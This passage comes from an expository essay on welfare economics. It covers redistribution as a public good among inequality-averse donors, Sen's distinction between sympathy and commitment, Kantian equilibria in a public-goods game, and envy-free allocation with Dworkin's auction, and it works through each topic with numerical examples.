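| The first gives 1 | 63.4 | 64.0 | −59.8 |
| Both give 1 | 64.2 | 64.2 | −57.6 |

A rich person who gives 1 alone loses 0.6. The giver loses the 1 itself and another 0.4 from falling behind the other rich person, and gains only 0.8 from the smaller gap to the poor person. If both rich people give 1, that gap shrinks by 3, which is worth 1.2 to each of them, so each gains 0.2. The gains continue until each has given 30 and everyone has 70. All three prefer that to where they started, but neither rich person will give alone.

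Each would match the other's gift, however, since when one gives, the other gets 64.2 by joining in and 64.0 by holding back. A reliable promise would therefore be enough. It would not be enough in an example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, where two people have 1 unit each and a third, who is selfish, has nothing. The first two don't care about each other, but they value a unit in the third person's hands at two-thirds of a unit in their own. Someone who gives a unit away always loses 1 and gains two-thirds, so neither gives, even if sure that the other will. Yet if both gave everything, the third person's 2 units would be worth 1⅓ to each of them, more than the 1 each gave up.

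In both cases the poor person's income is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone who cares about it, whether or not they paid. Hochman and Rodgers (1969) built a theory of income transfers on this idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, this work gave economists an efficiency argument for redistribution, and the economist James Buchanan at first went further than his colleagues Hochman and Rodgers before rejecting the approach. Schmidt likewise concludes from the newer models that redistributive taxes can solve the donors' problem of acting together. The argument is attractive because the Pareto principle alone favours the more equal distribution here, without any comparison of one person's utility with another's.

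### How far the argument reaches

The three-person example depends heavily on its numbers. Among *n* people, a tax of 1 on each of the richest shrinks the sum of each one's gaps to everyone else by *n*, so it lowers their average penalty by βn/(n − 1). This reduction exceeds the tax only if β is above (n − 1)/n. The threshold is a half for two people, which is the point at which a dictator starts to share, two-thirds for three people, and 0.99 for a hundred. The average β in the meta-analysis described in the previous section was about a third. Under the plain Fehr–Schmidt formula, the market outcome in a large society is therefore efficient given its prices, unless the richest are almost indifferent between a dollar for themselves and a smaller gap.

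Dufwenberg and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with real charity and trace it to an assumption that a dollar adds as much to a rich person's internal utility as to a poor person's. They drop that assumption in another example. As an illustration, suppose half of a large population have 100 each and the other half have 4 each, and everyone's internal utility is the square root of their income, so 10 for the rich and 2 for the poor. The poor are selfish, while each rich person adds the average internal utility of everyone else, which is 6, for a total of 16. If every rich person gives 5 to a poor one, the rich have 95 and the poor 9, and a rich person's total rises to about 16.12. A rich person who gives 5 alone loses about 0.25 and barely changes the average. The difference between how giving alone and giving together affect a rich person's total does not shrink as the population grows.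 But even in this example, redistribution benefits the rich only if poverty is deep. If they gave the average half as much weight, the poor would need to have less than 4 per cent of a rich person's income.

Manski uses the same logic to separate how people act from what they would choose for society. He proves that if preferences are separable and each person is too small to affect the overall distribution, people choose selfishly whatever they think about equality. The same person, put in charge of policy, might give up some of their own prosperity to make society more equal. Someone who gives nothing to charity and votes for higher taxes on people like themselves may therefore be consistent. Manski doubts that economists will learn much about preferences for equality from market behaviour, and recommends surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical situations.

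Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that when people already give to the poor, donors respond to a small tax-funded transfer by cutting their gifts by exactly the same amount. Suppose two donors each give 10 to a poor person, and the government then takes 3 from each and passes it on. If each donor now gives 7, everyone ends up with what they had before. The donors chose this outcome before the tax and can still reach it, so they choose it again. The transfer helps the poor only if it is large enough to replace private gifts altogether, or if the government changes what donors gain from giving, for instance by subsidising donations. In the example with 100, 100 and 10, there were no gifts to replace, so a tax would help the poor person from the first dollar.

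Pasour (1981), in *Pareto optimality as a guide to income redistribution*, objects that the Pareto principle, strictly applied, cannot justify a transfer that leaves anyone worse off. The three-person example supports this objection. If one of the two rich people is selfish, a tax of 1 on each leaves the selfish one 1 worse off, and a tax on the other alone leaves that person 0.6 worse off. No transfer to the poor person would therefore benefit everyone. Since even the broad samples included selfish people, a national tax that every taxpayer welcomes seems very unlikely.

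Economists who study optimal taxation choose the tax system that scores highest on a social welfare function, usually assuming self-centred preferences, and do not require unanimity. Manski proposes that the planner also count how people feel about the distribution, by adding the average utility they get from how opportunities are spread to the average utility they get from their own choices. With one selfish rich person in the example above, taxing both rich people 1 each raises the sum of utilities from 102 to 105.6. The total amount of money stays at 210, and all of the gain comes from people's dislike of inequality. A planner who uses this sum must treat utilities as comparable across people and accept that feelings about the distribution should count. A later section discusses whether they should.

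The kind of transfer matters as well as its size. In *Welfare, Workfare, and Pareto Optimality*, Peterson (1973) compared a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, with a subsidy to low wages, and found that which is Pareto optimal depends on what donors care about. For example, a donor who wants poor people to be better off by their own standards may prefer the negative income tax, while one who wants them to work may prefer the wage subsidy.

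### Where people stop behaving as if they were selfish

The argument about Ann's shopping holds only if her purchases do not affect others and her tastes do not depend on what they have. Status goods violate the second condition. Suppose Ann values only the apples she has beyond half of Bob's number, so that her utility is (a − a_Bob/2)^(2/3)b^(1/3). With 12 to spend, she buys 8⅓ apples if Bob has 2 and 8⅔ if he has 4. Status competition gives a different reason for redistribution. *Efficiency and equity in a society-economy integrated model* (Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Snower, 2021) shows that when inequality is high and people compete hard for status, redistribution can benefit everyone by reducing the effort they waste competing.

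Heidhues and Riedel point out that separable preferences are rare among the other-regarding preferences people could logically have. They add that this rarity does not make separable preferences unrealistic, since selfish preferences are rarer still.

Some purchases directly harm third parties. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* describes laboratory markets with a cheap product that hurt someone outside the market and a costlier one that did not. Selfish traders would have traded only the cheap one, but about 45 per cent of the products traded were harmless. Buyers paid more for these, but not enough to cover the full extra cost, so sellers bore the rest.

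Contributions to a public good, such as a park, likewise change how well off others are. A selfish person contributes until the last dollar brings them exactly one dollar of benefit. At that point, giving another dollar costs the giver almost nothing on balance and benefits everyone else, so an altruist gives more and a spiteful person gives less. Heidhues and Riedel show that the extra giving can be an inefficient form of charity. In one of their examples, a rich person who wants a poor neighbour to be equally well off spends on the public good until both have the same amount left for private consumption. The two could produce the same amount of the public good more cheaply by sharing the work evenly.

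Under uncertainty, even people with separable preferences respond to what others do. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, Ann and Bob each have internal utility equal to the square root of their income, and Ann can move income between rain and sun at equal prices. If she were selfish, she would take 10 in each. But Bob will have 14 if it rains and 6 if it is sunny, and when Ann is behind him she loses half the gap in their internal utilities. Moving 1 from sun to rain lowers her average internal utility by about 0.004 but reduces her expected envy by about 0.039, so she moves it. Her best insurance now depends on Bob's. Schmidt argues that this can cause herding in asset markets, where people buy houses they expect to lose money on to avoid being left behind if prices rise. The effect can disappear when the economy as a whole faces no risk. Selfish, risk-averse people would then insure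 themselves fully, so the gaps between them would be the same in rain and sun, and Heidhues and Riedel show that this outcome remains an equilibrium in most of the standard models.

Schmidt adds the requirement that contracts specify everything that matters. Employment contracts do not, because an employer cannot write down or check every task. In his model, a fair-minded worker compares the wage with the halfway point between what the worker could get elsewhere and what the firm earns from minimal effort. If those are 40 and 100, the worker does the minimum at any wage up to 70 and works harder above that. A firm may then pay more than it has to, so wages no longer settle where supply and demand would meet if everyone were selfish.

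Charity is the most awkward case. Millions of people make small donations to large charities, although one such gift makes no noticeable difference to the distribution of income. Manski acknowledges that his result does not fit this behaviour. A person who cared only about how much the poor end up with would keep the money and hope that others gave, so these donors must want something besides the outcome. They may enjoy giving, or they may think they ought to do their share whatever others do.

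## Acting on principle instead of maximising utility

A person may donate out of a sense of duty even without enjoying it. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) argued that such conduct undermines the usual way of inferring people's welfare from their choices. He first distinguished two ways of being concerned about others.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sympathy, in Sen's sense, is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. If hearing about torture makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen considers action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because someone who is pleased by other people's pleasure can increase their own utility by helping.

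Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that sympathy need not lead to any action. Ann may be happier because Bob had a good harvest that she had nothing to do with. The separable preferences in the previous section can describe this feeling, which changes Ann's welfare but not what she buys. In Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy only if it benefits both somebody else and the person acting, who would not have done it otherwise.

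Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than another available act. He then widens the definition to include choices that happen to be best for the chooser, as long as the chooser would have made them even if they weren't. For example, if Bob shares his bread because he promised to, he acts from commitment even when this wins him a valuable customer, provided he would have shared it without the customer. Committed choices can therefore raise or lower the chooser's welfare. Peacock concludes that the reason for choosing distinguishes them from other choices.

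Sen's argument about choice and welfare has four premises.

1. Economists who infer welfare from choice assume that whatever a person chooses is at least as good for that person as the options they turned down.
2. Someone acting from commitment may choose an option that is worse for them than another they could have had.
3. People sometimes act from commitment.
4. The choice alone does not reveal whether it came from commitment.

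So the fact that someone chose an option does not show that it was best for them. The second premise is true by definition, so a critic has to attack the third, and might say that Bob keeps his promise only to avoid feeling guilty. Sen can accept that Bob would feel guilty if he broke the promise. He only needs to deny that avoiding guilt is always the reason for keeping a promise.

Sen illustrates the problem with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. The reply is sound if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's enjoyment of the large one would have pleased him. But if he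 would have taken it because he thought it was the proper thing to do, he may be worse off with it even though he would have chosen it.

Sen does not think commitment matters much when people buy apples for themselves, but he expects it to matter more for public goods. He notes that people are often committed to a group larger than themselves and smaller than humanity, such as a class or community.

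### Can a utility function absorb every motive?

The standard theory can accommodate Bob's promise. An economist can give him a utility function that assigns a higher number to sharing the bread than to keeping it, so that he maximises utility by sharing.

Sen accepts that anyone whose choices are consistent can be described as maximising utility, and calls this "definitional egoism". It follows if preferring *x* to *y* simply means choosing *x* when *y* is available, and utility is a number that records such preferences. But a number that only records a person's choices does not measure how well off that person is. If "utility" means welfare instead, the claim that people maximise it is a claim about their motives, and may be false. Sen objects that economists expect one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral judgements and actual choices. He writes that a person with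 no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

Hausman would count every consideration that matters to Bob, including the promise, as part of Bob's preferences, so that Bob does what he most prefers. This is tidier than Sen's description of commitment as choosing against one's preferences, but it leads to the same conclusion about welfare.

Becker and others had broadened the idea of self-interest to include concern for others. Sen later argued in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) that people can also have good reason to follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. For instance, Bob might care more about a hungry stranger than about Ann but still give Ann the bread he promised her.

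### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

Economists have built two main models of people who follow a principle like "do what you would want everyone to do", an idea they trace to Immanuel Kant. John Roemer keeps people's preferences as they are and changes the question they ask before acting. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put the principle into the utility function.

We can compare them in a game where Ann and Bob each have 12 and can give any part of it to a park. Each person's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the total given. If both give 4, for example, each keeps 8, the park gets 8, and each has a payoff of 64.

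This is also the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own gift. If Bob gives *y*, Ann's payoff from giving *x* is (12 − x)(x + y), which is highest when x = 6 − y/2. If both follow this rule, each gives 4.

Roemer (2010) calls a list of contributions a Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer everyone's contributions to be multiplied by some common factor. If Ann and Bob both give *g*, each gets (12 − g) × 2g, which is highest at g = 6. The park then gets 12 and each payoff is 72, so both do better than in the Nash equilibrium. If Bob gave 6, Ann could raise her payoff to 9 × 9 = 81 by giving only 3, but a Kantian does not act on that comparison. Roemer argues that this is not irrational, and that people don't need to be altruists to cooperate. A critic can answer that Ann controls only her own gift, so she is wrong to ask what would happen if both gifts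 changed unless she has grounds to expect Bob to reason in the same way.

Kantian equilibria are efficient in what Roemer (2018) calls strictly monotone games. In these games, everyone always gains when others do more, as with gifts to a park, or everyone always loses, as with catching fish from a shared lake.

To prove this for the park, suppose Ann and Bob are in a Kantian equilibrium where both give something, and some other pair of gifts would make one of them better off and the other no worse off. Say Ann's gift in the new pair is *r* times her old one and Bob's is at most *r* times his. If both old gifts were multiplied by *r*, Ann would give the same as in the new pair and Bob would give at least as much. If Bob gives more, Ann prefers the multiplied gifts to the new pair, and therefore to the equilibrium. If he gives the same, the multiplied gifts are the new pair, which one of them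 prefers to the equilibrium. Either way, someone would want to rescale both gifts, so the starting point was not a Kantian equilibrium.

The proof holds only if both gifts are above zero. If neither gives anything, multiplying their gifts has no effect, so giving nothing is also a Kantian equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 for each.

Unequal wealth causes a further problem. If Ann has 15 and Bob has 9, Ann would want each of them to give 7.5, while Bob would want each to give 4.5. Roemer therefore uses proportional changes. In the Kantian equilibrium, they both give half of what they have, so Ann's payoff is 7.5 × 12 = 90 and Bob's is 4.5 × 12 = 54. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann gives 7, Bob gives 1, and each has a payoff of 64. The Kantian outcome is efficient, but it leaves Bob worse off than the Nash equilibrium, as it does in this game whenever he starts with less than four-ninths of the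 money.

*Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) shows the same for a public good and two people with logarithmic preferences, and also that the outcome depends on what people imagine changing. If Ann and Bob consider rescaling their private spending instead of their gifts, they are in equilibrium whenever that spending adds up to 12, such as 6 each, or 10 for Ann and 2 for Bob. All of these outcomes are efficient, so Ann and Bob still have to agree on one.

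Roemer's principle can leave someone worse off, which Grillo (2026) considers an important limitation because cooperation is supposed to benefit everyone involved. In Grillo's alternative, people start from the Nash equilibrium and share the gains from cooperating equally. Ann would then give 9 and Bob 3, and each would have a payoff of 72.

### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull proposed their model in 2013. If π(x, y) is Ann's payoff when she does *x* and Bob does *y*, her utility is

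U = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

The last term is what she would get if Bob acted as she does, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives it. She is selfish if κ is 0 and fully Kantian if κ is 1.

If her κ is one third and each player starts with 12, her utility in the park game simplifies to ⅔(12 − x)(2x + y). It is highest when x = 6 − y/4, so if Bob has the same κ, both give 4.8.

| Both players are | Each gives | Park gets | Each one's payoff |
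|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (Nash equilibrium) | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Homo moralis, κ = ⅓ | 4.8 | 9.6 | 69.1 |
| Kantian (Roemer, or κ = 1) | 6 | 12 | 72 |

Alger and Weibull give an evolutionary reason why such preferences might exist. If a rare type of person meets its own type a third of the time, and ordinary people otherwise, its average payoff is the same mix of π(x, x) and π(x, y) as in the formula. Preferences with a κ of one third therefore do well when a rare type meets its own type that often.

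Two complete altruists, who each count the other's payoff as much as their own, would also give 6 each. An economist who sees these gifts can't tell whether Ann and Bob are altruists or Kantians. The difference appears when Ann expects Bob to give some other amount.

| Ann expects Bob to give | Selfish Ann gives | Altruistic Ann gives | Kantian Ann (κ = 1) gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
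| 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

To separate these motives, researchers therefore need to know what people expect of each other. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024), Boris van Leeuwen and Alger had participants play ultimatum games, prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, and trust games, in which one player can hand over money that grows and the other decides how much to return. They asked participants for their expectations as well as their choices, then estimated a utility function that included κ and Fehr and Schmidt's two inequality parameters.

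Participants varied widely, but a model with two groups fitted the data fairly well. One group combined Kantian morality with inequality aversion, and the other combined it with spite. So the Kantian motive seems to operate together with feelings about other people's payoffs, including hostile ones. The estimates don't show that participants were asking themselves Kant's question, because someone who cooperated on another principle, such as never letting down a partner, could also have a positive κ.

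In a different test, published in 2022, Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger varied the probability that a person's decision would take effect. Someone who cares only about outcomes should make the same choice at any probability, because the decision affects outcomes only when it takes effect. Someone who also cares about doing the right thing may give more when the decision is unlikely to take effect, since the expected cost is lower but the act of choosing is the same. Participants' decisions changed with the probability, which is hard to explain if they cared only about who ended up with what. This only partly supports Sen's third premise, because people might also like to think of themselves as generous when it costs them little.

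### When choices mislead about welfare

In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) discuss Norma, a character invented by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma always splits money equally with her friend because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and would prefer somebody else to make the decision and give her everything.

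Suppose the sum is $10 and Norma's guilt at keeping it all would be as bad as losing $6. Keeping everything is worth $4 to her and sharing is worth $5, so she shares. If a third party gave her the $10, she would feel no guilt and the money would be worth the full $10 to her. An economist who took her choice as a guide would wrongly conclude that she is better off when the government splits the money.

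Asking Norma whether she wants to hand over the decision doesn't help. If she knows that the other person will give her everything, she is still responsible for the result, so she refuses. In general, we can learn from a choice only how someone ranks the options on one menu. If we add any constant to Norma's utility from every option on a menu, her choices don't change, so we cannot infer from them how much she likes facing one menu instead of another.

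Bernheim and colleagues tested whether real people resemble Norma. In some rounds, participants acted as dictators and chose, for example, between getting $2 while a partner got $0.50 and getting $4 while the partner got nothing. In other rounds, a computer imposed one of the same allocations, and the partner would learn that the participant was not responsible. After each decision, participants rated seven reactions, including guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness and a sense of fairness, from 1 to 5. The researchers used the dictators' choices to estimate how much weight people put on each reaction, then applied the weights to the allocations the computer had imposed.

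Participants were better off with any allocation when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves, as long as they did not see the alternatives. The difference was larger for less equal allocations, so participants' choices exaggerated how much they benefited from the fairer option. Their choices could even suggest that they would rather be assigned the fairer option when they would rather be assigned the less equal one. Knowing that a better-paid alternative existed also lowered people's well-being.

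Other researchers have tried to measure the discomfort of such decisions by letting people opt out. If someone is indifferent between $2 and a decision that would bring them $3, the decision seems to cost them $1. In an experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, the chance to share and the chance to opt out each made the other less attractive, and the usual calculation typically understated how much people gained from the chance to share. Asking people how happy or satisfied they were was not enough either, because other feelings helped to predict their choices even after accounting for those two answers.

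These findings matter for studies that infer how much redistribution people want from how much they give in experiments. Manski's voter, from the previous section, gives nothing to charity but supports higher taxes on people like themselves. Norma shares whenever someone asks her to, but would be happiest if the government left her money alone. A researcher who relied on their private gifts would underestimate how much redistribution the voter wants and overestimate how much Norma wants.

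Bernheim and colleagues assume that people ultimately want only to be in certain mental states, which can include feelings about how others fare. They accept that this assumption is controversial. It may also distort the estimates for people who act from commitment. If Bob shares his bread only because he promised to, but reports that he would have felt guilty otherwise, the method will attribute his choice to guilt and give guilt too much weight. It will then overestimate how much better off he would be if somebody else made the decision.

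## Envy-freeness and equal incomes

In most of the theory of fair division, economists ignore feelings about other people, so Ann and Bob again care only about their own apples and loaves. Many allocations are Pareto efficient, and a common way to narrow the choice is to ask whether anyone would prefer somebody else's bundle. If nobody would, the allocation is envy-free.

After Ann and Bob trade from the equal split, she has (8, 4) and he has (4, 8). Ann values her own bundle at about 6.35 and Bob's at about 5.04. Bob's tastes mirror hers, so he also values his own bundle at about 6.35 and hers at about 5.04, and neither would swap. The equal split is also envy-free, since the two bundles are identical, but it is not efficient. Giving Ann everything is efficient, but Bob would envy her.

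The economist Jan Tinbergen discussed the envy-freeness test in a few pages in 1953 and said he had developed it in conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. According to Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007), Duncan Foley usually gets the credit because his 1967 work made the test known. Serge-Christophe Kolm analysed it at length in a 1972 monograph. In 1974 Hal Varian called envy-free allocations "equitable", and "fair" if they were also efficient. He meant this only as a minimal requirement, since it depends only on people's tastes and the total amount of goods.

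### Envy, equal shares and equal welfare

In this technical sense, Ann envies Bob if she would prefer his goods to her own. Fleurbaey notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that she can therefore "envy" someone she doesn't know exists. If Ann felt the emotion of envy, she would have an other-regarding preference and would be worse off when Bob had more, even if she had no use for what he had. Thomson once tried the more neutral term "permutation-acceptable" but kept the customary name in his survey.

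Envy-freeness also differs from proportionality, which requires that everyone find their bundle at least as good as an equal share of everything. Suppose Ann has 7.5 apples and about 3.53 loaves, and Bob has the rest. This allocation is efficient. Ann values her bundle at 5.83 and Bob's at 5.56, so she does not envy him. But she values the equal split at 6, so the allocation is not proportional.

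An allocation can also be proportional without being envy-free, although with convex preferences this takes at least three people. Suppose two people with Ann's tastes and two with Bob's share 24 apples and 24 loaves. Each bread lover gets (4, 8). One apple lover gets (7.6, 3.8), which she values at 6.03, and the other gets (8.4, 4.2), which she values at 6.67. Everyone prefers their bundle to an equal share, and the allocation is efficient, but the first apple lover would rather have the second one's bundle. Envy-freeness rules this out because it requires that people with the same tastes get bundles they find equally good.

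The test also does not require people to be equally satisfied. Ann and Bob each compare the two bundles by their own ranking, so nobody has to find out whether Ann enjoys her apples more than Bob enjoys his bread.

### Why an equal-income market passes the test

Suppose everyone has the same income and buys the best bundle they can afford at the going prices.

1. Bob's bundle cost no more than his income.
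2. Ann has the same income, so she could have bought Bob's bundle.
3. She bought the best bundle she could afford, so she does not prefer Bob's.

The same holds for every pair of people, so the allocation is envy-free. It is also efficient, by the first welfare theorem. In the apples-and-bread economy, Ann could have spent her 12 on Bob's (4, 8), but she chose (8, 4).

The argument depends on equal incomes, because if Bob were richer, Ann might not be able to afford what he bought. It also assumes that market-clearing prices exist, which they do if people always want more of each good and have convex preferences. Without convexity, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. In 1999 François Maniquet proved that in some economies every efficient allocation gives somebody at least as much of every good as somebody else, and more of at least one. Skills cause another problem,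 discussed in the next section, because Ann cannot buy Bob's talent.

### When no other allocation passes

For Ann and Bob, the equal-income market allocation is only one of many that are efficient and envy-free. Across these allocations, Ann's bundle ranges from 7.36 apples and 3.41 loaves to 8.59 apples and 4.64 loaves. Someone who favoured Bob could choose the first without making Ann prefer his bundle.

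Varian showed in 1976 that this range can disappear when people's tastes vary continuously. Suppose a very long line of people runs from the keenest bread lover to the keenest apple lover, and neighbours have almost the same tastes. Suppose also that an allocation is efficient and envy-free, and that bundles change smoothly along the line.

An efficient allocation has prices at which nobody could buy a better bundle for what their own costs. At those prices, people value any small change in their bundle in proportion to its cost, so if Ann's neighbour had a bundle that cost slightly more than hers, she would prefer it. Since she does not envy her neighbour, the neighbour's bundle cannot cost more, and the same reasoning from the neighbour's side shows that it cannot cost less. In symbols, if person *t* has the bundle z(t) and the prices are *p*, envy-freeness requires p·z′(t) = 0. So p·z(t)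 is the same for everyone along the line, and each person has what they would have bought with an equal income.

The result comes from the variety of tastes, so adding more people with the same tastes does not produce it. In a society of a million Anns and a million Bobs, each Ann could have 7.5 apples and 3.53 loaves, and the allocation would still be efficient and envy-free. Lin Zhou (1992) got around this with a stricter test, under which nobody may prefer the average bundle of any group to their own. The allocation fails this test because the average bundle across all two million people is 6 apples and 6 loaves, which each Ann prefers to her own. *Fairness and Formation Rules of Coalitions* (Donnini and Pesce 2021) builds on Zhou's finding that, in large economies with smooth preferences, only equal-income market allocations are both efficient and free of this stricter kind of envy.

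Anyone who accepts both efficiency and envy-freeness for a large and varied society must therefore accept nearly equal incomes. This conclusion is much more egalitarian than either premise looks, but it concerns the division of goods that nobody worked to produce.

### Choosing from the same set

Kolm read envy-freeness as a kind of equal opportunity. An allocation is envy-free exactly when everyone could have chosen their bundle from the same set of options. If an allocation is envy-free, the bundles people have form such a set. For example, Ann would choose (8, 4) and Bob would choose (4, 8) if each were offered both. Conversely, if everyone chose from the same set, each person could have chosen anyone else's bundle, so nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

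The equality of opportunity may be hypothetical, because an official who knew Ann's and Bob's tastes could give them these bundles without offering a choice. But if the official had to ask people what they liked, nobody could gain by claiming somebody else's tastes, which is why economists who study optimal taxation use a version of the test.

Fleurbaey's entry includes another argument for the test, based on neutrality between tastes. It places two requirements on a rule for selecting allocations. The rule must give equally good bundles to people with identical tastes, and it must still accept an allocation after people's tastes change so that their own bundles rise in their rankings. Suppose the rule accepts an allocation in which Ann envies Bob. Both then acquire the same new tastes, in which each bundle ranks higher than it did for its owner but Bob's still ranks above Ann's. The rule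 must still accept the allocation, although Ann and Bob now have identical tastes and Ann's bundle is worse. This contradicts the first requirement, so the rule can accept only envy-free allocations. Louis Gevers showed in 1986 that if the allocations must also be efficient, the rule must select the equal-income market.

### Dworkin's auction

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the test its best-known philosophical use in 1981. He asked what it would mean to devote an equal share of resources to each person's life, and relied heavily on Foley's and Varian's idea, according to an *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy*.

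Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything there. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and an auctioneer sells the island's resources. Anyone may ask for a lot to be split into smaller ones. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells, and anyone dissatisfied can have the auction run again. When it ends, nobody prefers another person's purchases, because everyone could have made the same bids.

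An equal division would also pass the test, but Dworkin did not think this was enough. Suppose someone traded everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gave each survivor an identical share. Nobody would envy anyone, but a survivor who hated both could fairly complain that the choice of goods had favoured other people's tastes. In the auction, every survivor's bids help determine what is for sale and at what price. The price of a good therefore reflects how much other people wanted it, and so what they give up when someone else has it.

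Pomona College's lecture notes *Dworkin on equality* describe this as a surprising argument for markets, which people usually blame for inequality. Dworkin claims that we cannot define an equal share of different resources without a market to price them. The claim is vulnerable because an equal-income market is sufficient for envy-freeness but not always necessary, as Ann and Bob's range of allocations shows. The proof also would not apply to a real auction that had indivisible lots or too few bidders to be competitive.

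### Expensive tastes and handicaps

Dworkin developed the auction partly as an alternative to equality of welfare. Suppose two survivors have 12 shells each. One loves champagne, at 4 shells a glass, and the other loves beer, at 1 shell a glass. Each gets the same pleasure from a glass of their favourite drink. The beer lover can buy 12 glasses and the champagne lover only 3. Making them equally happy at these prices would mean giving the champagne lover 19.2 shells and the beer lover 4.8, enough for 4.8 glasses each. As Orsolya Reich summarises Dworkin's view, no society should give champagne lovers more resources than beer lovers. The original division passes the envy test because the champagne lover could have bought the same 12 glasses of beer.

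The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people often don't choose their tastes, so an expensive taste can be as much bad luck as an illness. Dworkin answered that people do not usually regard their own tastes as misfortunes, but that a craving someone would rather not have can count as a handicap. The dispute is about which of a person's features count as circumstances, and comparing bundles cannot settle it.

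Handicaps raise a harder problem. Suppose Ann needs a wheelchair that costs 5 of her 12 shells, while Bob spends all 12 on food. If we compare only goods, Ann does not envy Bob, because his bundle has no wheelchair, but she has only 7 shells left for everything else. Amartya Sen concludes from such cases that judgments of justice should compare people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. This requires deciding how much mobility, for example, counts against education, whereas the envy test uses each person's own ranking.

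We could instead treat health and bodily powers as part of each person's bundle. Suppose ten survivors have 12 shells each, and one of them is blind. She would stop wanting to swap places only if she had ten times as many shells as each of the others. She would then need about 63 shells, leaving about 6.3 for each of the other nine. If no amount were enough, the transfers would continue until the others had almost nothing.

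Dworkin therefore asked how much insurance people would buy if they had equal wealth and faced the same odds of a handicap. In this example, full cover would give them a nine in ten chance of living on 6.3 shells instead of 12, and most would probably choose less. Lecturers at Pomona College conclude that the insurance scheme may be the best anyone can do for handicapped people, but it does not satisfy the envy test. Matthew Clayton describes Dworkin's theory as applying the envy test to external resources and hypothetical insurance to personal ones such as health. This compromise is reasonable, but the envy test then no longer defines equality for some of the most important differences between people.

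Philippe Van Parijs proposed a weaker requirement, under which redistribution continues only while everyone prefers one person's bundle to another's. If a single survivor thought that being blind with 30 shells was as good as having sight with 10, the blind survivor would get 30 and the rest 10 each. This limits transfers, but one person's unusual tastes could determine how much a blind person gets.

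### A difference that nobody cares about

Thomson gives a geometric example in which everybody is indifferent between two efficient allocations but only one is envy-free. We can also build a numerical example, in which Cara and Dan share 9 apples and 15 loaves. Dan cares only about how many items he has. Cara does too, as long as apples and loaves each make up at least a third of her items. If one makes up less than a third, she has no use for the surplus of the other, so she values her bundle at three times the number of the scarcer item.

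| | Cara has | Dan has | Cara values her own at | Cara values Dan's at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (6, 4) | (3, 11) | 10 | 9 |
| After | (5, 5) | (4, 10) | 10 | 12 |

Between the two rows, Cara swaps an apple for one of Dan's loaves. She still has 10 items and he still has 14, so neither is better or worse off. But in the second row she would rather have his bundle. If a fair allocation must be envy-free, an exchange that neither of them minds has made a fair allocation unfair.

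This counts heavily against the test for anyone who thinks fairness should depend only on how good each person's situation is for them. A defender of resource equality can reply that Cara has a complaint only after the exchange. But Dan has 14 items to her 10 in both rows, and whether she has a complaint depends on the mix of apples and loaves in his pile.

Equal-income markets avoid the problem. Suppose Cara and Dan each had 12 to spend at the same prices, then moved to another allocation that both found just as good. Neither new bundle could cost less than 12, or its owner could have done better in the market by spending the difference. All the goods together cost 24, so each new bundle costs exactly 12. Each person could have bought the other's new bundle, so there is still no envy.

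### Olson on two kinds of envy

When no envy-free allocation is available, economists have tried to find the one with the least envy. Fleurbaey points out in *To Envy or To Be Envied?* that the original envy-freeness test does not distinguish a little envy from a lot. In 1974, Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman proposed counting the pairs in which one person envies the other. Another measure is how far the envied bundle would have to shrink to end the envy. If Ann has (3, 3) and Bob has (9, 9), Bob's bundle would have to shrink to a third of its size.

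In any efficient allocation, at least one person envies nobody. If everyone envied somebody, we could start with Ann, move to someone she envies, then to someone that person envies, and so on until we reached a person we had already passed. Everyone in that circle could then take the bundle they envied and be better off, so the allocation would not have been efficient.

In *The Solidarity Solution*, Olson (2020) argues that minimising envy is not always fair, because not all envy supports a claim. She distinguishes personal envy, which depends on who has which bundle, from impersonal envy, which does not. If an official gave Ann (4, 8) and Bob (8, 4), and each preferred the other's bundle, their envy would be personal, because swapping the bundles would remove it. If the bundles were (9, 9) and (3, 3), the envy would be impersonal, because whoever got the smaller bundle would prefer the larger.

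Olson applies this to jobs, where a bundle is a kind of work together with its pay. She rejects equal pay because it undercompensates people whose work is dangerous or unpleasant. To find fair pay, she revises a thought experiment that Dworkin considered and abandoned, in which everyone is equally talented and can take any job. If sewer work and office work paid the same, everyone might choose the office, so pay for sewer work would have to rise until people were willing to do both. Someone who would like to be a surgeon at the resulting pay, but lacks the skill, has only a personal complaint.

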